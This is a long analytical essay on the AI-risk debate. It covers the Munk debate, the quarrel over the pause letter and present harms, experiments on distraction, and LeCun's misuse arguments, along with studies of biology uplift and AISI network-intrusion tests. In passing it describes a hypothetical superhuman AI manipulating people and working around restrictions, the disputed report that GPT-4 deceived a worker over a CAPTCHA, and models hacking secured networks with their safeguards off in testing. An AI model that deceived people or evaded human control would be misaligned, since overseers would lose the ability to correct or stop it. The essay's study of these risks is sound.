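Timelines do affect urgency. Bengio reminded Griffiths that people had taken decades to do "not much" about climate change, and argued that they should start on AI safety early for the same reason. One speaker in the debate compared the situation to sailing towards a waterfall, with Bengio worried about what lay ahead and Mitchell doubting that there was a waterfall at all. A timeline is like the distance to the waterfall in that it affects how soon the crew must steer away, but it doesn't settle whether the waterfall exists.

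Timing affects whether a threat exists only if the resolution has a time limit. Suppose superhuman AI has a 30% chance of arriving within 30 years and a 90% chance within 200, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. The risk is then 3% over the shorter period and 9% over the longer one. Evidence that progress will be slower than expected lowers the first figure but may hardly affect the second.

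Mitchell in effect added a time limit to the resolution. She told Griffiths that she couldn't say what AI would be like in 500 years, and confined herself to what people could foresee. The present tense of "poses" gives that reading some support. If the resolution had said "within the next 30 years", her doubts about progress would have been directly relevant.

A speaker could also argue that if AI arrives later, people will have more time to make it safe. That would lower the one-in-ten chance, so it would reduce the risk in the resident's sense even without a time limit. The argument assumes that people would use the extra time.

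### Whether language models are the route

LeCun told Griffiths that language models were "intrinsically unsafe", that they would not reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger, and that better designs would replace them within five years. But the resolution concerns AI research and development as a whole. The failure of one design would make extinction less likely only if no other design could replace it, and LeCun couldn't claim that, because he was working on another design. Mitchell was in a better position to use the argument, since she doubted that any approach would come close to human intelligence soon.

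On the other side, Bengio said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind about the danger. He thought they still lacked deliberate reasoning, which he called "System 2", and that researchers might add it in a few years or a few decades. The models' success was some evidence that the field was moving faster than he had expected. Like Mitchell's doubts, that is evidence about when superhuman AI might arrive, not about what it would do.

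The probability that superhuman AI will arrive is easy to confuse with the probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe. Even von Wendt, who agreed with Bengio and watched the debate closely enough to make a table, mixed them up. His table originally gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote to him that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

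Progress since 2023 has counted against the arguments based on the limits of language models. LeCun said then that they could not reason or plan, and in a later talk he still listed both among four abilities they lacked, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. But by late 2026, systems based on language models were working through long chains of reasoning and completing software projects with many steps. LeCun's five years do not run out until June 2028, but so far nothing has replaced language models as the leading approach. He could reply that the newer systems owe much to extra training and tools. Slow progress was also never his main defence, and in the later talk he thought human-level AI could be five to ten years away, probably through other designs.

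Mitchell's position has weakened more, because it depended on timing. Before the debate she corrected a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A person had guided GPT-4 throughout, and it had no access to the web. The correction was a good one, and it removed a piece of evidence that people had used to support the concern. But AI systems now use the web routinely, so the correction is weak evidence of what they can do today.

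The shortest timelines on the other side were also wrong. Tegmark told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years, "or maybe even next year". Two years later, no system could do every job better than people.

### What governments should do

Tegmark wanted AI companies to prove that powerful systems were safe before releasing them, as drug companies must with new medicines. LeCun wanted open development, in which millions of people would check AI systems as they check Wikipedia. Mitchell compared calls to severely restrict AI with calls to halt vaccines over unfounded fears, and said people would lose benefits in science, health care and education.

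These arguments mostly don't address the resolution. The lost benefits are a reason not to restrict AI, but they don't make extinction less likely. Tegmark's proposal isn't evidence that extinction is likely either, since regulators also require tests of medicines that turn out to be harmless. Byrnes complained that all four speakers and the moderator had slipped into discussing policy, and remarked that one can think alcoholism is a big problem without wanting Prohibition back. Byrnes considered existential risk from AI a very big problem but was still mildly opposed to a proposed ban on training large models.

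But this item on the list is too broad, because a claim that a government should act concerns only the remedy, while a prediction about whether it will act also concerns the danger. Mitchell told Griffiths that she was very optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI, and agreed with him that they had so far managed to regulate gene editing. If she is right, less risk remains after precautions, so her remark answers the resolution in the resident's sense. Tegmark's history of medicine also bears on the danger, because it gives a reason to doubt that AI companies will take enough precautions voluntarily. He said that drug companies had also asked the public to trust them, until scandals led to regulation.

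*Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a better resolution might have been "We should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity." Arguments about vaccines, medicines and Wikipedia would then have been relevant. Under the actual resolution, someone who shared Byrnes's views had to vote with Tegmark, even though Tegmark wanted a pause and Byrnes did not. Someone who wanted strict laws against biased and misleading AI, but didn't expect it to kill everyone, had to vote with LeCun.

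## Present harms offered as a reply to future risks, and the reverse

Three months before the Munk debate, the organisers of an open letter supported their call for a pause in AI development by citing a group of researchers who had written about biased and misleading AI. Max Tegmark had helped lead the call as president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The researchers replied within days that the institute was worried about the wrong things.

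### The paper and the letter

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. They first cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that text collected from the internet overrepresents privileged people's views, that models repeat the resulting biases, and that the datasets had grown too large for anyone to document. They also thought researchers were wasting effort on language models, which they called stochastic parrots because the models string words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

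Readers tend to assume that fluent text means something, which makes its errors hard to spot. In one of the paper's examples, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" on Facebook, software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The paper also gives an example of misuse, in which extremists fill message boards with machine-written posts to attract recruits. It does not discuss loss of control.

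The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) opens by warning that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could do grave harm to society and humanity. It cites "extensive research" for this, listing 12 works in a footnote, including the Stochastic Parrots paper and Tegmark's own book. The letter then asks whether people should automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood information channels with propaganda. It mainly calls for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

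In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark said that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". By that standard, Bender and her co-authors' paper was a bad citation. They had described risks to society, but they had also argued that language models don't understand language, so they were very unlikely to endorse a sentence about human-competitive intelligence. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, also cited in the footnote, had a similar complaint. She had argued that present-day AI could already influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

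### The reply

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these recommendations. They wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", and listed three: worker exploitation and data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few people's hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce.

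It is too strong to say that the letter addresses "none" of the present harms. The letter asks about propaganda, proposes liability for harm caused by AI, and says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make decisions about AI, a line that Gebru and her co-authors quote with approval. But it doesn't mention exploited workers, stolen data or bias. The pause would also have done nothing about harms already under way, since it covered only the training of new systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) confirms that systems already on the market could stay in use.

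The researchers treated loss of control roughly the way they accused the institute of treating present harms. They called the risk "hypothetical" and "imagined", but every future danger is hypothetical until it happens. The closest they came to an argument was saying that talk of digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and "misattributes agency" to them. This answers the concern about loss of control only with a further premise, such as that people can always stop a system that has no understanding or agency. They may well have believed something like that, which would make their reply relevant, but the premise is doubtful because a computer virus understands nothing and can still be very hard to stop. The 2021 paper also described models that only produced text, and AI systems now do much more than that.

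The institute's FAQ appeared on the same day as the researchers' statement. In it, the institute answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether the letter meant it wasn't concerned about present harms. It listed bias, misinformation and environmental damage among the harms it found "deeply concerning", pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, and called present and future risks "not mutually exclusive challenges". This is a good answer to anyone who thought the institute didn't care, but it doesn't rebut the complaint about the letter, because an organisation can care about two problems and still propose a remedy that helps with only one. Problems that aren't mutually exclusive can also compete for resources, as schools and hospitals do when they share a budget.

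### What "distraction" can mean

Gebru and her co-authors wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with a fantasised utopia or apocalypse. People who call future risks a distraction may mean that the risks are not real, that they are real but matter less than present harms, or that talking about them takes attention and money away from present harms.

Of these, only the claim that the risks are not real denies the danger. The others are about priorities and can be sound objections to an agenda. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could still think that a particular summit spent too long on that risk.

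Speakers often make several of these claims at once. Melanie Mitchell, who had argued at the Munk Debate that existential risk distracts from present harms, made all three in a 2024 interview with *El País*. She called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", then said that focusing on it "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". A UK House of Lords committee was more careful, adding that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee still thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

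A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AI did pose risks at the time, but that doesn't make a later disaster less likely. The editorial's advice about what to discuss also depends on the premise that discussing one risk leaves less room for the other.

That premise is harder to check than it looks. Suppose a committee of lawmakers spends ten hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. After a wave of warnings about extinction, it spends 30 hours, 12 of them on extinction. The share for present harms has dropped from 100% to 60%, but the time has risen from ten hours to 18. To know whether the warnings helped or hurt, one would have to know how much time the committee would have spent on present harms without them. If it would have spent 25 hours, the warnings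 reduced that time by seven hours, but if it would have spent ten, they increased it by eight.

Even a proven loss of seven hours would be a distraction only if those hours would have been better spent on present harms, and that depends partly on how likely extinction is. So the complaint about attention can't be fully separated from the argument about extinction risk.

### The distraction argument in premises

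Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the paper that quotes Mitchell's interview, turn the complaint into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
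- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract. Neither premise concerns the probability of extinction, so the argument could be sound even if AI were about to cause it.

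For each alleged effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fears. Executives had power over policy before anyone discussed extinction, and those in the tobacco and energy industries typically downplayed risks. Companies do respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did when it took Gemini's image generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

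Against the second premise, they say that attention is not always zero-sum, and that worry about extinction may lead people to consider other risks too. They accept some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may be a priority for reducing present harms but do little to prevent extinction. They conclude that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported".

Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute. That doesn't refute anything in the paper, but it is a reason to look for places where he and his coauthors were too easily satisfied. One is their treatment of Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a bill that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes as aimed largely at existential risks. The California legislature had already passed the bill, so lawmakers had spent time on it despite the veto. Another is their finding of no evidence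 that talk of existential risk increased investment. Such an effect would be very hard to detect alongside that of ChatGPT, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think there was none.

The reconstruction also leaves out one of the best points in the 2023 statement. Gebru and her co-authors said that describing AI systems as minds leads people to trust the systems' output and to hold the machine responsible instead of the company. If they are right, such descriptions do harm directly, and would do so even if attention were unlimited.

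### Three experiments on worry

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

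Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

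The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate risks. The figures in brackets are P-values, which give the probability of a result at least that far from zero if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted them because they tested many hypotheses at once.

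| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only clear effect was an increase in concern in Study 1. One result in Study 2 points towards distraction, since people who had read about existential risks expected immediate risks to have less impact. That result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from Study 3's figures puts the true effect between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a drop as large as Study 2's is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

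Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The article's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, where the researchers report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went further than the title, taking the study to show that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

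The experiments tested whether worrying about one risk makes a reader worry less about another. Participants could give every risk a ten, whereas a committee has limited time for hearings. The existential headlines also didn't displace other headlines, because the control group read none, but on a real front page a story about extinction may take the place of one about bias. And the participants were members of the public who saw a few headlines once, whereas critics are worried about editors, donors and lawmakers.

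### News, laws and money

Extinction does not seem to have dominated news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks were the fifth most common of the six risk categories, and environmental risks, which the Stochastic Parrots paper discussed first, were the least common.

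American state governments seem to have been more hopeful than worried about AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that reports by 18 state committees on AI emphasized its benefits more than its risks, and often discussed the risks only superficially. If present harms got too little attention in those states, enthusiasm for AI is at least as plausible a cause as fear of extinction.

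The evidence from national governments is more mixed. Swoboda and co-authors point out that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The Trump administration then began dismantling Biden's policies, which it described as barriers to innovation, so concern about extinction was not what displaced those measures. But the British government held an international summit in 2023 that emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and co-authors defend this emphasis by comparing the summit to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, provided that someone deals with the present harms of AI.

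*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk. That money was diverted from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have given it to such work. Funding for present harms continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the pause letter, it granted the group another $1.33 million over three years. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, though, so a change of priorities might have shown up only later.

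Researchers on the two sides also have little to do with each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps over 6,000 papers and finds that the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are only weakly connected. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the split influences which risks governments and companies prioritise and which they sideline, and they recommend starting from research problems that the two fields share. Their argument suggests that the quarrel itself may lead people to neglect risks of either kind, a possibility that the usual distraction argument leaves out.

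### "Extinction would be worse"

People who warn of future risks make the opposite mistake when they respond to a report of present harm by saying that extinction would be worse. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods, came close to this in an interview broadcast by CNN (2023) on 2 May, just after he left Google to speak about the dangers. Jake Tapper asked if he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out. Hinton said their concerns were "rather different" from his, and that they "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

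Hinton noticed, as many speakers don't, that he and Gebru were talking about different things. The difference may explain why he hadn't joined in. But her warnings deserved support if they were true and important, and a larger danger elsewhere doesn't make them less true.

The case of the man arrested over a mistranslated "good morning" shows why pointing to a greater future risk doesn't answer a concern about present harm. The concern is that translation software makes mistakes, that fluent wording hides them, and that police act on the result. Even if a takeover by machines would be incomparably worse, the software would still make as many mistakes, and police would be just as likely to act on them.

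A speaker could make the comparison relevant by adding that there isn't enough money or attention for both problems and that the worse one should come first. Hinton didn't say that. He asked for "a big effort" on preventing a takeover, which is compatible with also fixing translation software. Even with the addition, the reply would only be about what to do first, and would give no reason to doubt that the software harms people.

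The severity of a danger also doesn't settle what to do first. In an invented example, spending $1 million on testing translation software would spare 50 people a wrongful arrest. With about eight billion people alive, the same money would save 80 lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, but only 0.08 if it reduced the chance by one in 100 billion. The case for spending it on preventing extinction is very strong in the first calculation and weak in the second, and nobody can measure reductions that small.

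One way to avoid the difficulty is to count everyone who might live in the future. Gebru and her co-authors accused the institute of longtermism, which in its strong form holds that the far future matters more than anything else. If trillions of future lives count as much as present ones, even a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs 50 arrests. Some people who warn about AI believe this. It is a legitimate linking premise for a claim about priorities, but a speaker who relies on it should state it, because many listeners would reject it.

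A better reply would explain what the speaker's own proposals would do for people whom AI harms now. The institute could have given such a reply, since its letter asked for audits and liability as well as the pause, and those two measures could cover a biased or inaccurate system already on the market. Swoboda and co-authors similarly suggest that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk.

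Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, objected to Hinton's remark in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She found it "stunning" that anyone would say present harms, which fall most heavily on groups such as black people, women and disabled people, were not existential. But Hinton was talking about the survival of humanity, while Whittaker was talking about what happens to particular people. Both can be right, so her objection doesn't refute his comparison, though it does challenge the idea that only a threat to everyone is serious enough to act on.

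When the interviewer asked whether people should not worry about AI wiping out humanity, Whittaker said there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness". Hinton had not mentioned consciousness on CNN. He had said that a system much smarter than people would be good at manipulating them and would know how to program, so it would find ways around restrictions. Whittaker then said that people "can still unplug the servers". This does address the danger Hinton described, because it disputes the premise that people would fail to stop the system, though his point about manipulation was a reason to doubt that they would act in time. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

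## Limits of current AI offered as a reply to worries about misuse

Like Meredith Whittaker, Yann LeCun has argued against fears about AI by pointing to what it lacks. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he listed four abilities that intelligent systems need: understanding the physical world, remembering things persistently, reasoning, and planning. He said that large language models had none of these, or had them only in a very primitive form. If he was right, that is a reason to worry less about a language model taking over the world, but it is less clearly a reason to worry less about what a criminal might do with one.

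### LeCun's reasons

LeCun gave this list when the host, Lex Fridman, asked why language models would not lead to superhuman intelligence, not in reply to worries about misuse. Nearly two hours later, Fridman brought up biological weapons, and LeCun gave other reasons. They then discussed AI takeover and mass persuasion.

| Reason LeCun gave | Concern it touches | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
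| Language models can't really reason or plan | Mainly loss of control | They are less able to act against people on their own |
| AI will improve gradually, and people will add guardrails along the way | Loss of control | People can correct mistakes before they become fatal |
| AI will not want to dominate unless someone builds that desire in | Loss of control | A powerful system is less likely to seek control |
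| Good AI systems can fight bad ones | Loss of control and misuse | Someone can stop a rogue system or a criminal's system |
| A language model doesn't help a weapon-maker who has a search engine and a library | Misuse | The attacker is no better off |
| Making a weapon takes practical skill that a model can't supply | Misuse | Instructions alone are not enough |
| Biological weapons endanger the side that uses them | Misuse | Fewer people want to use them |
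| Personal AI assistants will filter out manipulation | Misuse | Fewer manipulative messages reach anyone |
| Countermeasures follow new technology, and breakthroughs spread quickly | Misuse and concentration of power | Nobody keeps a decisive lead for long |

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract arguments from the podcast's transcripts. It summarises one of LeCun's conclusions as the claim that catastrophic risks, such as rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and persuasion attacks, are overstated and manageable. This describes his attitude fairly, but most of his reasons apply to only one of these three risks. Someone who remembers the conclusion but forgets the reasons could easily defend all of it by saying that AI can't plan.

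Fridman asked LeCun to imagine a system that could convince anyone of anything. LeCun answered that such a system would have to get past each person's own assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam. This reply addresses the concern about persuasion without relying on the limits of AI, but it is a forecast, and it requires nearly everyone to have such an assistant and let it screen what they see.

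### The person supplies the plan

A colour photocopier can't reason or plan, but it was useful enough to counterfeiters that manufacturers designed copiers to block the copying of banknotes. The copier does only the copying, while the counterfeiter decides to commit the crime, chooses the notes and works out how to spend them.

People can divide the work with a language model in the same way, so the model's missing abilities protect the public only to the extent that the user lacks them too. As in the example of the hospital's computers, what matters is how much the model raises the attack's chance of success.

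A model's autonomous ability, meaning what it can do when given a goal and left alone, is different from the help it gives a user. A photocopier has no autonomous ability but helps a counterfeiter a good deal. Conversely, a very capable model may be little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

Worries about loss of control depend mainly on what a model can do on its own, while worries about misuse depend mainly on how much it can help someone do harm. The two overlap because if a model can carry out an entire attack, a criminal with no skill needs to supply only the goal. The claim that language models can't plan is therefore somewhat relevant to misuse. If they can't, that offers some protection, but only against people who couldn't plan an attack themselves.

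### When limits do answer the worry

Citing a limit of current AI answers a worry about misuse if the speaker adds that the model gives attackers nothing useful beyond what they already have. LeCun added this premise when he said that a language model "doesn't help you design or build a bioweapon" if you already have a search engine and a library. His reply therefore addresses the concern by the test in the first section, though whether it is true remains an open question.

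LeCun's second argument was that having instructions is very different from carrying them out. He said that even a team of 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen engines before one worked. Fridman connected this to the limits they had discussed earlier, saying that turning written instructions into physical results takes knowledge the instructions don't contain, and LeCun agreed. Language models' poor grasp of the physical world is a limit that does bear on misuse, because the attacker needs help carrying out the instructions.

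This second argument, that the lab work is hard, can't show by itself that a model adds nothing. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 probability of finding reliable instructions and then a 0.01 probability of carrying them out, for an overall probability of 0.005. A model that always gave reliable instructions would raise the overall probability to 0.01. The risk would still be low because the lab work is hard, but the model would have doubled it. LeCun also needed his claim about search engines to conclude that the model adds nothing.

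Fridman also read out a joke of LeCun's in which someone invents the ballpoint pen and people demand a ban because it could spread hate speech. The joke works because a pen lets people do almost nothing they couldn't already do with a pencil. Later in the interview, LeCun compared AI to the printing press, which he said had helped bring about the Enlightenment and also 200 years of religious conflict in Europe. He thought the press had done more good than harm, which is a reason not to ban it. But by that comparison AI greatly increases people's ability to do both good and harm.

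### Harm from unreliable systems

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March 2023, a year before the interview, Marcus agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, but he was more worried about the risks. In the near term, he worried about "Mediocre AI", meaning systems that are unreliable but widely used and have access to other software. He thought power mattered more than intelligence, and wrote that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world".

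The limits of AI are part of this concern, because a system that reasons badly makes more mistakes and does more harm if people rely on it anyway. Someone who answers Marcus by saying that language models can't reason is agreeing with one of his premises.

Marcus also worried about criminals. Unreliability can help protect the public from them, because a model that gives wrong instructions is less useful, but how much it helps depends on the crime. He quoted a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that language models could make online fraud faster, more convincing and more common. A fraudster can throw away bad drafts and send thousands of good ones, so errors are less of an obstacle than they are for someone working with a dangerous virus, who can tolerate few mistakes.

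One of his examples was the story that GPT-4 had tricked a worker into solving a CAPTCHA, which he took to show what a model could do "in the hands of a bad actor". Melanie Mitchell pointed out that a person had guided GPT-4 throughout. Her correction weakens the story more as evidence that AI deceives people unprompted than as evidence about misuse, since a bad actor would also guide the model. But a bad actor can also lie to a worker without AI, so the story is weak evidence that the model adds much.

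### Measuring what a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published a method for working out how much a model adds to a risk. An open model, as they use the term, is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces, which determine how it behaves) anyone can download. Its developer can't monitor how people use it or take it back. They defined its marginal risk as the extra risk to society compared with existing technology, closed models or some other baseline. An analyst works it out in six steps:

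1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps by using AI themselves.
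6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

LeCun's comparison with a search engine applies to the fourth step, and his filter against manipulation applies to the fifth. He said much less about the first and last steps. "An attacker" could be a lone student or a government laboratory, and a model that is useless to one may help the other.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases, and neither judgment depended on whether the model could reason. They judged the risk low for tools that automatically find flaws in software, because attackers had long had such tools, defenders could use the new ones as well, and there was no evidence yet that criminals had used open models in this way. They judged it considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent. Photo-editing software had existed for decades, but open image models let people without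 editing skills make pictures of specific individuals, and good defences were hard to find.

The paper also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. It noted that this didn't make those studies wrong. A critic can fairly say that such a study hasn't shown an added risk, but not that it has shown there is none. LeCun's claim that studies increasingly suggested language models don't help was open to the same objection. The paper mentions two studies from 2024, possibly among those he had in mind, that found no significant increase in access to dangerous biological information compared with the internet. A study with few participants can easily miss a real effect.

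How much risk a model appears to add can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time with a search engine, and each of five successive models raises that rate by one percentage point. The success rate with the fifth model is then one point higher than with the fourth, but five points higher than with the search engine. The smaller figure is useful to a developer deciding whether to release the fifth model, but the public needs the larger one to see how much AI has changed the danger. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing models with existing tools, but notes that most evaluations don't do so systematically.

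The method covers only part of what people mean by "AI risk". Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, did not weigh benefits against risks, and acknowledged that the method can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A finding of low marginal risk is a good reply to a worry about a particular misuse, but it doesn't address loss of control.

### Biology: answers and lab work

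Two studies from February 2026 tested LeCun's two claims about bioweapons almost separately, with models from around mid-2025.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some had language models and the internet, while others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had expert scores. This counts heavily against the idea that a language model is no more useful to a novice than a search engine. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, and answering questions on a computer is very different from making a weapon.

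*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Their tasks resembled steps in making a virus, although the researchers left out some of the difficulties of a real project. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use leading language models with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

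This gives LeCun's point about lab work only moderate support, because so few people in either group finished that the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with language models also tended to get further before they failed. When the researchers pooled the results across tasks, their best estimate was that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

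The studies used many of the same models, so the differences in their results probably come more from the tasks than from the technology. They also show that how well a model performs alone can differ greatly from how much it helps a user. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so testing only the models would have overestimated what those novices could achieve. More practised users might have got more out of the models.

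### Cybersecurity: models that plan the attack

A model that attacks a computer network doesn't need anyone to do lab work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest test network so far, which has stronger security than earlier ones and no planted way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI reports that in April the best model completed an attack on a much easier network in only three of ten attempts. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised even the institute.

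A system that finds its own way through a secured network can plan well enough to be dangerous, whatever the theoretical importance of LeCun's four abilities. OpenAI includes this kind of ability in its definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal, so the person who sets the goal no longer has to plan the attack.

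Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These points are relevant to worries about misuse, because an ordinary criminal would face safeguards and defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found limits in separate tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

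Outside the laboratory, AI seems to be giving criminals more modest help. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen these attacks rise since September. The agency said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack, which sounds like LeCun's linking premise. But it also said that AI was making attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper.

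A tool that gives criminals no new abilities can still help them a lot. A criminal who attacks ten companies a month and succeeds 1% of the time averages one break-in every ten months. If AI lets the same criminal attack 500 companies a month with the same success rate, the average rises to five break-ins a month. Because this increase comes entirely from the number of attempts, a study that measured only the chance of success per attempt would not detect it.

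LeCun's prediction about countermeasures has come partly true. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026. But it also reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A patch also protects only the organisations that install it. And a criminal needs only to be ahead of one poorly defended victim, so attacks could succeed even if, as LeCun expected, bad people do not have better technology than good people.

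Chismon's warning is also relevant to the low risk that Kapoor and colleagues found for tools that detect software flaws. In their sixth step, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Because they stated these assumptions, a reader in 2026 can check whether each one still holds.

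### Irrelevant replies and outdated ones

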